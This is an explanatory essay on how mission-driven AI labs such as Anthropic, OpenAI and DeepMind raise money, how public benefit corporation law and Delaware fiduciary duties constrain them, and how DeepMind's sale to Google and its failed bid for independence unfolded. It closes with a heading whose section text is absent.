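# How mission-driven AI labs raise capital and deal with their investors

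## What investors buy, and how a company can bind itself to a mission

A mission-driven AI lab is a company that develops artificial intelligence and says it exists for a purpose beyond profit, such as making advanced AI safe. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. DeepMind, now part of Google, came before both. Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines, Inflection and Elon Musk's xAI came later. Their founders mostly believed that AI could transform or endanger society and that people with the right motives should help build it. Building it takes more money than almost any earlier private venture, and investors who put up that much usually want a profit.

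In return for their money, investors get economic rights and voting rights. Economic rights are a claim on profits and on the proceeds if someone buys the company. Voting rights are a say in electing the directors and approving major decisions. An ordinary share carries both, but lawyers can separate them, and many attempts to protect a mission do this. Buyers pay extra for enough votes to control a company. Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI* puts the usual premium at 20 to 30%, and sometimes far more.

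### Why the labs need outside money

A lab's main cost is computing power, or "compute", meaning the specialized chips and data centers it uses to train its models and run them for customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.28 billion. It spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models, about four times the $2.4 billion it spent to serve customers (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

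A lab also has to order computing capacity years before it knows what customers will pay for it. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Anthropic had taken on $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing and stretching to 2045. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. At that pace, revenue would fall slightly short of the payments due, even before wages. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that a lab that orders too little loses customers to competitors, while one that orders too much may not earn enough to cover the cost.

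OpenAI plans to spend on the same scale. A company presentation from July 2026 put compute and infrastructure costs at about $856 billion from 2026 to 2030, according to a *Financial Times* report recounted in Stan (2026), *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. OpenAI expected revenue of roughly $36 billion in 2026, and expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it brought in over the five years.

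The two companies need capital for somewhat different reasons. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still held $131 billion of it. Little of the money has therefore covered past losses, and much of it backs commitments to future payments.

### The kinds of money

Donations bring a lab the fewest obligations to its funders. A donor to a charity receives no shares and no claim on profits, and can demand little beyond the terms attached to the gift, so the donor's main power is to stop giving. OpenAI began with donations in 2015, but they were far too small to pay for what it wanted to build.

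Venture equity is the usual next step. A venture fund buys a stake in a young company, nearly always as preferred stock, which pays out ahead of the common stock that founders and employees hold. Suppose a fund pays $100 million for a fifth of a lab. If the lab later sells for $300 million, a fifth of the price would be only $60 million, so the fund uses its preference to take its $100 million back first. If the lab sells for $5 billion, the fund converts to common stock and takes $1 billion. Preferred investors also commonly negotiate the right to receive regular financial information, invest in later rounds, and veto a sale of the company or a change to its charter.

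Investors may also get a board seat. This gives them less power to direct the company than it might seem, because a director owes loyalty to the company and its stockholders as a whole, not just to the investor who nominated them. Some investors settle for an observer, who attends meetings but cannot vote.

A convertible note is a loan that turns into shares later, often at the next funding round and at a lower price than new investors pay. Until then the holder is a creditor, who can demand repayment but does not vote. Notes can also produce an accounting loss when the company's stock rises. Mowshowitz explains that this happened at Anthropic, which reported a loss of about $80 billion because it had to book the increased value of the shares it owed to noteholders as a cost.

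A cloud company can pay for a stake in an AI lab partly in credits, which are vouchers for time on its own machines. The cloud company gets shares and a customer that cannot spend the credits elsewhere, in exchange for computing time the lab would have bought anyway.

Credits overlap with strategic investment, where the investor is also the lab's supplier, customer or competitor. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* announced $110 billion of new investment: $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia and $30 billion from the Japanese group SoftBank. It also announced a partnership with Amazon and a supply of computing from Nvidia, so some of the money was likely to return to the investors. Google and Amazon are among Anthropic's largest backers and also supply its computing. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that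 Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion for cloud capacity, whether or not it uses it. A strategic investor can therefore have leverage beyond its shareholding, because a lab has no product if it loses its supplier.

The OpenAI deal also shows how dilution works. The deal valued the company at $730 billion before the new money and $840 billion after it. If the whole $110 billion bought shares on those terms, the new investors would own about 13%, and someone who had held 10% would now hold 8.7%. That person's stake is worth no less, but it carries a smaller share of the votes. A founder who raises money round after round can lose control this way without selling a share, unless a special class of stock prevents it.

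Finally, a company can sell shares to the public. Anthropic did this on November 19, 2026, and raised $81.3 billion. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) calls it the largest initial public offering in history. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares were offered at $83 and closed their first day just over $97. The gain went to the people who had bought at $83, because a company receives money only for the new shares it sells. In later trading, investors pay each other.

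The class of share determines what public investors can demand. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers them Class A stock, which carries one vote per share. The company's strategic partners mostly hold Class N stock, which has the same economic rights but almost no votes. Other classes carry votes but no claim on profits.

### Before and after a listing

A private company can choose its investors, turning away a fund that dislikes the mission, and can share information only with its backers. It also controls when employees can sell their shares, usually through a tender offer, in which the company or an outside investor buys shares from staff at a set price on a set date. Without these offers, researchers whose wealth is locked up in the company's shares may leave for a rival that pays in cash.

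Most of this changes when a company lists its shares. Anyone can then buy them, and *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offered shares for individual investors. Employees can sell their shares on the market, though often not all at once. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of theirs on the first day, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). The bank Needham began covering the stock the same day, with a price target of $150 a share.

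Securities law also regulates how a company going public communicates with investors. When Anthropic (2026) submitted a draft filing in June, it published only a short notice, under a rule that limits what a company may announce before an offering. A company must make the offer itself through a prospectus, and the company and its directors can be sued if the prospectus is misleading. Anthropic's prospectus includes more than 90 pages of risks, among them "existential risks to humanity" (Law360, *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*). After listing, a company must report quarterly results and may not give favored investors important news before everyone else.

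### What directors owe stockholders

Contracts and corporate law both protect investors. For most large American companies, that corporate law is Delaware's. It requires directors, as part of their fiduciary duties, to inform themselves properly and to put the company and its stockholders ahead of their own interests.

A dispute over the classified-ads site craigslist tested how far directors may put other goals ahead of stockholders. The site's two controlling stockholders, who ran it largely as a community service, had adopted measures to limit the influence of eBay, a minority owner. In *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* (2010), the Delaware Court of Chancery struck down two of the measures as breaches of duty and let a third stand. The judge wrote that directors who choose a for-profit form must promote the company's value for its stockholders.

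Scholars still argue over how strict the rule is. Miller (2023), in *Delaware Law Requires Directors to Manage the Corporation*, says the matter was settled long ago in the stockholders' favor and complains that eminent law professors have denied this for decades. The dispute matters less in daily business, because courts rarely second-guess directors who can connect a decision to the company's long-term value. A lab's board could defend a good deal of safety spending on that ground.

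Directors have much less discretion when the company is being sold. In *Revlon, Inc. v. MacAndrews & Forbes Holdings, Inc.* (1986), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors facing a takeover may consider other groups only if stockholders also gain something from it. Once a sale is under way, directors become "auctioneers charged with getting the best price for the stockholders", a phrase from the case quoted in Bainbridge's *The Geography of Revlon-Land*. According to the law firm Pillsbury's note *Revlon in Review* (2016), this duty applies when the company is up for sale, when its break-up is inevitable, or when a deal will change who controls it. The reasoning is that stockholders who are about to be cashed out will have no long-term stake in the company, so they benefit from a higher price but not from a promise about the company's future conduct.

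Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 is the standard example. The board first resisted with a plan that would take effect if anyone acquired 15% of the stock without its approval, and Musk warned that directors who acted against shareholders risked liability (Fortune, 2022). The board then agreed to sell. *How Twitter Pushed Stakeholders Under The Bus* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Toniolo, 2023) concludes that Twitter's leaders bargained for the shareholders and for themselves, and disregarded the employees and the values the company had professed for years.

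Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses the case to explain what a different legal form might do. He told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that even if the directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police the public square, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. This goes a little further than the doctrine, since Delaware courts have allowed boards to refuse an unsolicited bid they honestly think too low. But an ordinary board has very little room to refuse when, as in Gadinis's example, the price is generous and the only objection is to the buyer.

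### What a public benefit corporation changes

Since 2013, Delaware has offered a corporate form meant for this problem, the public benefit corporation (PBC). Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both PBCs. The rules are short and are in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter.

Under section 362, a PBC is a for-profit company that names one or more specific public benefits in its charter. The wording can be so broad that it is hard to name a product launch it would forbid. For example, Anthropic's first charter, from 2021, committed it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's cultural, social and technological improvement, as Willison (2026) found in documents obtained from the state.

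Section 365 requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the benefit named in the charter, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give each. A director meets this duty by making an informed decision, free of conflicts of interest, that at least some sensible person could approve. This low bar protects a board that leans toward profit as much as one that leans toward the mission. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director with no conflict of interest who gets the balance wrong has not acted in bad faith or disloyally, so stockholders will seldom win damages from directors personally. In Gadinis's example, the Twitter board could have either turned Musk down or sold to him.

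Section 367 limits who may go to court over the balance. The plaintiffs must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company they need only the lesser of 2% or $2 million worth of stock. Anthropic's offer price implied a value of about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). The arithmetic is then:

- 2% of $1.5 trillion is $30 billion, so the $2 million limit applies.
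- $2 million ÷ $1.5 trillion is about 0.00013% of the company.
- $2 million ÷ $83 is about 24,100 shares.

The exemption did not apply before the listing. At the $965 billion valuation of Anthropic's last private round, in May 2026, a plaintiff or group of plaintiffs would have needed roughly $19 billion of stock to sue. Going public therefore let many more people sue who might want to defend the mission, even though people usually describe a listing as a threat to a mission. It equally let holders sue who think the company spends too much on its mission.

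Under section 365, directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is supposed to serve, and those people cannot sue to enforce the balancing requirement. Someone injured by a product can still sue under other laws, but "humanity", the named beneficiary of Anthropic's charter, has no standing. Section 366 requires the company to report on the benefit to stockholders at least every two years, against standards the board picks, but does not require it to make the report public.

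The PBC form also doesn't change who elects directors, so investors with most of the votes can replace a board that gives up too much profit. Together with the board, they can also drop PBC status, which took a two-thirds vote until 2020 and now takes a simple majority. The statute permits directors to favor the mission, but founders who want a firmer commitment have to create it themselves. OpenAI once capped its investors' profits, and Anthropic let a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no direct stake in the company, elect most of its board. Fortune (2026) counts only three for-profit companies that have ever had guardians with the power to override investors, namely OpenAI, Anthropic and Ben & Jerry's.

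### What the labs tell investors

Investors have to accept these terms, and some may pay less for the shares because of them. Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that Anthropic's PBC status could lead some to discount the stock. The labs share a few arguments in response.

The plainest reason to invest is the size of the possible return. In the video Anthropic made for prospective shareholders, Amodei said that "we can create an age of miracles", with humanity solving problems that had eluded it for millennia. In its July presentation, OpenAI projected that revenue would rise almost tenfold by 2030, to $350 billion. An investor can think success unlikely and still buy, because a one-in-ten chance of owning part of a $20 trillion company justifies a $2 trillion price on paper. A bet that is good for the investor can still be bad for the world, because a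 shareholder can lose only what the shares cost, while the worst outcomes in Anthropic's own list of risks would fall on everybody.

Labs also argue that safety attracts customers, because businesses want models that behave predictably and do not embarrass them. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from enterprises paying by use, which fits the claim but does not prove it, since those customers may like how well Claude writes code. The argument also applies only to safety work that is profitable. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly", and wondered whether competition would lead the labs to rethink their guardrails.

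The last argument is that a lab must have models as strong as anyone's to influence how the technology develops. Anthropic (2026) describes its work as "AI research and products that put safety at the frontier". The argument has some merit, because a lab with weak models has less to study, and governments and rivals have less reason to listen to it. But it is also very convenient for fundraising, because it makes every round of investment a requirement of the mission. It is also hard to see when a lab that accepts the argument could stop raising money. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI, and that it will not slow frontier development unilaterally. On that view, a lab has to keep raising money for as long as its competitors do.

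## DeepMind: venture funding, sale to Google and the failed bid for independence

DeepMind ran short of money before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the company in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. They funded it with venture capital for about three years, then sold the whole company to Google in January 2014 and relied on Google's promises to protect their mission. For years they tried to get a legal structure that did not depend on Google's goodwill, but Google ended the talks in 2021.

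### Raising money for an unfashionable aim

Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, had run a video game studio until it closed and then earned a doctorate in neuroscience. Legg had popularized the term AGI when most academics considered the goal naive. Suleyman cared more about immediate uses of AI, such as software for hospitals. The three had no product and chose to work in London, far from the investors most likely to fund such a project.

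The fullest account of these years is Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of DeepMind that draws on interviews with Hassabis and is fairly friendly to him. *Book Review*, a post on the blog Millicosm, retells how the founders met their first backer, Peter Thiel of the venture firm Founders Fund. Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a convention for people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence, and introduced him to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky then introduced them to Thiel.

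Thiel invested partly because the idea was so unpopular, according to a second *Book review* of Mallaby, on the forum LessWrong. This is normal for venture investors. A fund expects most of its companies to fail and makes its profit on one or two, so it looks for companies that are cheap because everyone else has dismissed them. Thiel was less keen on the location, and compared investing in British AI to investing in Cambodia, according to another *Book Review*, in the newsletter AI Book Review.

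The other early investors had mixed motives. Horizons Ventures, which invests the money of the Hong Kong businessman Li Ka-shing, was a conventional technology investor. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, already worried that advanced AI could be disastrous. Elon Musk said in 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on the technology, not for the return. According to a profile by the private bank LGT, Musk and Hassabis had met at Musk's rocket factory near Los Angeles, where each argued that his own project was the most important in the world. So at least two shareholders cared about how DeepMind developed AI as well as about their returns, but they held minority stakes, and minority shareholders can usually do little to stop a sale they dislike.

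By late 2012 Thiel had stopped investing in DeepMind because he found it too expensive and too mainstream. The LessWrong reviewer calls the second complaint "bizarre" for 2012. But that year Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto built AlexNet, a neural network that recognized images far better than earlier programs, and large companies began competing for the few people who understood the method. The complaint makes more sense in that context, since an investor who had bought early because nobody else was interested no longer had that advantage.

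The same competition raised salaries at DeepMind. The Millicosm reviewer writes that Hassabis was spending half his time looking for money in California and hated it. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Demis Hassabis Ignored Elon Musk and Sold DeepMind to Google* (2026) gives a more dramatic account, in which venture backers went back on commitments and left the lab in a funding crisis in January 2014. The reviews of Mallaby's book describe financial pressure that built more slowly. That is probably closer to the truth, because by January several rich buyers were interested and the founders could still bargain over terms.

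The pressure on DeepMind came as much from the structure of venture funds as from any one investor's willingness to take risks. A fund has to return money to its own backers within a fixed period, usually about ten years, so the companies it owns need to be sold or listed by then. DeepMind's founders expected their research to take decades. They could offer investors a profitable exit only by selling the company or by developing products, which would have taken people away from the research.

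### Choosing a buyer

Musk accidentally helped start the sale by bragging about his stake to Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, which brought DeepMind to Google's attention. Musk then tried to buy the company himself. The LessWrong reviewer points out that accounts differ on whether he or Google offered DeepMind more autonomy. Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. Musk, without Thiel's support, might not have been able to raise the money.

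Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis turned Mark Zuckerberg down after talking with him because Zuckerberg did not seem to see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. The founders accepted less money from a buyer they thought understood the project. An American board selling for cash might have struggled to defend that choice under the *Revlon* rule, which requires directors to get the best price. DeepMind was a private British company with a small group of owners, so it needed only their agreement to the deal.

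Google confirmed the purchase but not the price, and the reported figures vary widely. Robohub's *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (2014) quotes the news site Re/code, which put the price at $400 million, described the deal as largely a way to acquire talent, and said Page led it himself. Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, reported more than $500 million. Later accounts, including 24/7 Wall St.'s, give about $650 million. British newspapers reported £400 million at the time (roughly $660 million), so some of the variation may come from confusing pounds with dollars.

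The investors made a good profit in under four years when they sold their shares, but those who had invested out of concern about AI lost whatever influence they had over DeepMind. Musk stayed bitter about his failed bid, and a wish to counter Google was one of the reasons he helped found OpenAI in 2015.

### What Google promised

Google and DeepMind have never published the terms of the sale. Outsiders know about them only from the founders' later remarks and from reporters' anonymous sources. The evidence is stronger for some terms than for others.

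The ethics board is the best-attested term of the sale. Within hours of the news, Efrati reported that Google had agreed to set one up to prevent abuse of the technology, citing two people familiar with the deal. Five years later, according to 9to5Google's summary, a profile in *1843*, a magazine published by *The Economist*, described a signed contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. Under this contract, Google could not take control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own, and the ethics board would have sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created". If the description is accurate, Google made an extraordinary concession, since it would have given up control of the most valuable thing DeepMind might ever make. But the description comes from one unnamed person, and nobody has published the contract.

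The founders also said that Google had agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes or surveillance. Suleyman mentioned the condition publicly, and DeepMind staff have cited it ever since. It is not known whether the condition was a contract clause or an assurance from Page.

Two softer conditions were that DeepMind would keep some independence and stay in London. Hassabis wanted to show that someone could build a deep technology company in Britain.

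Even a signed agreement would have been hard to enforce. If the parties were Google and DeepMind, as the accounts suggest, then after the sale Google owned the only company that could sue it for a breach. As sole shareholder, Google could also appoint and remove DeepMind's directors, who could agree to change the contract. A stronger agreement would have included an outside party with its own right to go to court. Ben & Jerry's got similar protection when Unilever bought it in 2000, through an independent board that could sue Unilever. No account of the DeepMind sale mentions an outside party with that right.

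### The ethics board

The board, or an early version of it, met at least once, in what Mallaby describes as a tense meeting at SpaceX in 2015. Hassabis had invited Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Musk, partly to soothe Musk after the failed bid. Both men heard DeepMind's plans, and both were backing OpenAI before the end of the year. Hassabis felt they had used what they heard to double-cross him.

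The episode suggests that the people qualified to oversee a lab like DeepMind may also become its competitors. Hassabis wanted people who understood AI, took its risks seriously and had enough standing to argue with Google. In 2015 there were few such people, and some of them had the money and the motive to start a rival lab. Hassabis had hoped to gather the best researchers in one careful project, and the board was meant to make that project trustworthy. Musk, at least, wanted control, which a seat on the board did not give him.

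DeepMind never revealed who sat on the ethics board and for years declined to answer questions about it. In 2017 it set up a research unit called DeepMind Ethics & Society, with outside advisers including the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The unit could study and publish but had no power to stop a project.

DeepMind once tried public, independent oversight for its health work. The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had given it the records of about 1.6 million patients to build Streams, an app that warned doctors about kidney injury. DeepMind said it would never link the data to Google's accounts or products, and it appointed a panel of outside reviewers who published yearly reports. In November 2018 Google announced that it would take over the Streams team, and the panel ended. Google said the hospitals would still control their data. Critics answered that patients had accepted the arrangement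 because DeepMind was supposed to be separate. The reviewers had been independent and fairly outspoken, but they had no say over whether the company they reviewed would be restructured.

The Millicosm reviewer calls the plan for an oversight committee "a complete failure" and writes that no such committee exists today. No public record shows the board ever blocking or changing anything. It may have done so in private, but outsiders have no reason to rely on a board whose members and decisions are all secret.

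### The attempts to win autonomy

The founders began looking for a firmer arrangement soon after the sale. Accounts of the talks describe three structures, which differed in how much power and profit Google would have kept.

The mildest option was to make DeepMind a separate Alphabet company. Google had reorganized in 2015 under a new parent, Alphabet, which also owned a set of smaller businesses with their own chief executives and budgets. DeepMind would have become one of these businesses, reporting to Alphabet alongside Google. Hassabis would have had more freedom in daily decisions, and DeepMind's research would have been a little further from Google's product managers. Alphabet would still have held all the shares, so it could have reversed the change at any time.

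A company limited by guarantee, a British legal form that charities and clubs often use, would have gone much further. It has members instead of shareholders, and each member promises to pay a small sum, often £1, if the company fails. Because there are no shares, nobody can sell the company to a higher bidder or build up a controlling stake, and the articles usually forbid paying profits to members. The members still elect the directors, so control depends on who the members are. If DeepMind had taken this form with independent members, Google would have lost its economic rights and its votes, and would have had to protect its interest through contracts, such as a license to use the research.

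The founders called a third idea a "global interest company", a form that does not exist in English law. The name resembles that of the community interest company, which Britain created in 2004 for businesses with a social purpose. Such a company may have shareholders, but the law limits the dividends it can pay them and stops it from handing them its assets. A version on DeepMind's scale could have let Google earn a return on its investment while the company's purpose stayed fixed. OpenAI later tried a similar compromise by capping its investors' profits.

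The best evidence for the talks is Parmy Olson's May 2021 report in the *Wall Street Journal*, which Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* reproduces in part. Olson wrote that the founders had sought, among other ideas, a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they believed no single company should control AI as powerful as they were trying to build. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the effort was over, and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and how Google applied it.

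Olson's sources were unnamed, but DeepMind more or less confirmed the outline. The Verge's article *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021) quotes a spokesperson as saying that DeepMind had "of course" explored different structures within Alphabet over the years, and that it had operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support. The article also identifies the new reviewing body as Google's Advanced Technology Review Council. Google executives were to do the reviewing, although DeepMind's founders had wanted in 2014 a board that could restrain Google.

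Google said it refused because independence made no sense after it had put so much money in. This is hard to dispute from the point of view of Alphabet's shareholders. Alphabet had bought the company, paid for its losses every year and told investors that AI was its future. Handing the lab to a body without shareholders would have given all of this up, and Alphabet would probably have had to keep funding the research for years. A license could have secured Google's use of the technology, but it would not have stopped DeepMind from working with a competitor after it expired.

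The founders had some bargaining power because much of what Google had bought was talented people, who could leave. They reportedly sought money outside Google to make a threat to leave more believable. But Google owned all the shares and would not sell, so outside money could only have funded a new company. A departing team would have had to leave behind its code, models and computing power and then raise billions to replace them, and Hassabis had sold to Google in the first place to stop fundraising.

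The founders also lost their patron, Page, who had led the purchase and took the idea of AGI seriously. By about 2017 Hassabis was dealing with Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Mallaby describes considerable tension between them. The LessWrong reviewer says that Google's founders understood the future of AI better than Pichai but were not active enough in the company to offset his focus on the nearer term. Page stepped down as head of Alphabet in December 2019, and Pichai replaced him. Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin still held most of the votes and could have insisted on a deal for DeepMind, but there is no sign that they did. Suleyman, who had pressed hardest for an ethics and safety board, left DeepMind the same month for a policy job at Google and later co-founded another lab, Inflection.

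### A company with one customer

DeepMind's finances show how much it depended on Google. As a British company, it has to file annual accounts, which are unusually informative for a research lab inside a large corporation.

| Year | Revenue | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | £103 million | loss of £470 million |
| 2019 | £266 million | loss of £477 million |
| 2020 | £826 million | profit of £44 million |

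DeepMind lost about $660 million in 2019, as much as the highest reported price for the company when Google bought it five years earlier. DeepMind had been borrowing within the group to cover its losses, and also in 2019 Alphabet waived £1.1 billion in loans and interest that DeepMind owed to another group company.

DeepMind's profit in 2020 mostly reflects a change in what Google paid it. Its revenue came from other Alphabet companies, which paid it for research and development. Ignoring tax, the figures imply that costs rose by around 5%, from about £740 million in 2019 to £780 million in 2020, while revenue tripled. DeepMind might have done much more for Google's products that year, but nobody outside Alphabet can tell, because Alphabet controlled both the buyer and the seller and there was no market price.

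Google could use DeepMind's accounts to argue that it had covered the lab's losses for years and was entitled to decide its future. The founders could use them to argue for autonomy, on the grounds that by 2020 the lab was covering its costs, at prices Google had agreed to pay. But this would not have helped them much in a negotiation, because Google was DeepMind's only customer as well as its owner, and the lab could not have survived a quarrel with it.

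Google was more patient than a venture fund, but it still wanted something for its money. DeepMind worked on extending battery life on Android phones and cutting the energy use of Google's data centers, though The Verge reported that the financial benefits were unclear. Most of the lab could work on problems with no obvious customer. Its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, made a problem biologists had worked on for fifty years largely tractable, and Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

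### The merger with Google Brain

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google no longer felt it could keep two separate AI labs. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its in-house research group, to "significantly accelerate" its progress. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the move as an effort to keep from falling behind. Hassabis told Mallaby around then that this was wartime and that OpenAI and Microsoft had "literally parked the tanks on the lawn".

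Hassabis ran the combined unit, Google DeepMind, so he gained people, computing power and influence over Google's main products. But DeepMind lost its remaining separation from Google. The unit's chief task was now Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot and many of its other services. This also made the old condition about military use much harder to apply. In 2014 Google could have separated DeepMind's technology from its other products and kept it out of certain contracts, but after the merger that technology was the model Google's cloud business offered to all its customers.

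In August 2026 Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day and became its chairman, as well as Alphabet's chief scientist. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, is a senior vice president and answers to Pichai. Kavukcuoglu told staff that the mission to build AI responsibly for humanity's benefit had not changed. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late by then, and some people inside the company blamed low morale.

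### The weapons pledge and the staff

Google had also made a promise about weapons that was separate from the one in the DeepMind sale. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that ruled out certain uses, including weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms. The principles covered all of Google, but because they were company policy, Google could change them without anyone else's consent.

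Google removed the list in February 2025. Hassabis and another executive signed the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on national security, among other things. Hassabis had sold his company on the condition that its technology be kept from militaries, and he was now announcing the end of Google's wider pledge. He may have sincerely changed his mind, since the world looked more dangerous in 2025 than in 2014. Google did not need anyone else's consent, so it never had to persuade people outside the company that its reasons were good.

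On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements on using AI in classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). *Why I Left Google DeepMind* gives one side of the dispute, that of Alex Turner, a researcher who tried to stop Google from signing and left after he failed. Turner says he lobbied senior colleagues, including the chief scientist Jeff Dean, and proposed a framework that nobody evaluated. By his account, senior managers insisted that Google would not give in, and then it quietly signed. Hassabis afterwards maintained that the company's AI principles had not changed.

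More departures followed. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported in October that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, had left over Google's existing military contracts rather than speculative fears of an AI apocalypse. According to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), the BBC spoke to several others who had resigned or were about to. In August, Fortune (2026) had already described "one of the most damaging stretches of departures in DeepMind's history". Three current employees and one former employee told the magazine that delayed models, prominent exits and the internal fight over defense contracts had left insiders wondering whether Google had lost its way in AI.

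Some of those who stayed have tried to form a union. On November 12, 2026, two British unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that settles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), summarizing a report in *WIRED*, says about 1,000 staff would qualify. A union official accused management of refusing to negotiate and leaving the matter to human resources. Google DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to both supporters and opponents of the union.

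*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) puts the number of staff at 1,200. Much of the drive came from concern about the Israeli military's use of DeepMind's technology in Gaza. The organizers are asking for the right to refuse work on ethical grounds, such as work on systems that would let armies automate killing. In effect, they are using collective bargaining to seek what the founders failed to get through corporate structure.

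Unlike the old ethics board, a union would exist independently of Google and could call a strike. But when the committee orders an employer to recognize a union, British law requires the two sides to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, so Google could still decline to discuss which customers it serves. The organizers' influence would then depend on how much Google wants to keep its researchers. Google's desire to keep them was enough to end one contract and produce the AI principles in 2018, but not to prevent the classified-network agreements in 2026, although seven other companies had signed similar ones and Google would have been giving up business that its competitors were taking.

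### Outside investors again

Alphabet has allowed one part of Hassabis's work to take outside money. Isomorphic Labs, which he founded inside Alphabet in 2021 and still runs, builds on AlphaFold and uses AI to design medicines. *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) lists its three announced funding rounds as $600 million in March 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion in November 2026. *Isomorphic Labs raises $5B series C months after $2.1B round* (Taylor, 2026) notes that the last two came within six months of each other. The three rounds total $7.7 billion, nearly twelve times the highest reported price for DeepMind.

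The venture firms Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the November round (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). Alphabet and its venture arms GV and CapitalG invested again. The state-backed investors Temasek of Singapore, MGX of Abu Dhabi and the UK Sovereign AI Fund also took part. Isomorphic, which has not yet tested a drug of its own on patients, will spend the money on its drug-design models, research and first clinical trials. It declined to disclose its valuation, so outsiders cannot work out what share of the company the $5 billion bought.

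These investors are taking a long scientific risk of the kind that DeepMind's backers grew tired of in 2012, but two things make it easier for them. Drug companies make money in well-understood ways, through licensing deals and sales of approved medicines, and investors are used to waiting years for the returns. Alphabet can also let outsiders own part of a drug company without losing control of the models that its search and cloud businesses need, which it could not have done with DeepMind.

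Because Isomorphic has other shareholders, Alphabet could not fold it into Google, as it did with DeepMind, without dealing with them. Minority shareholders in a British company can go to court if the majority owner runs it unfairly at their expense. This legal protection covers the investors' money rather than the mission, and the investors might well welcome a merger at a good price. Still, it gives someone outside Alphabet a legal right to object, which nobody had in DeepMind's case after 2014.

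Google has also accepted a more independent arrangement for researchers who leave. When Hassabis stepped back in August 2026, Dean and three other senior researchers announced Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that Google will invest in and supply with cloud computing. Dean said it might make decisions "not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests". Google had refused to give DeepMind's founders roughly this freedom while they stayed inside Google. Dean could get it because he was starting a new company, while they were asking Google to give up something it already owned.

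### Whether the sale was a good bargain

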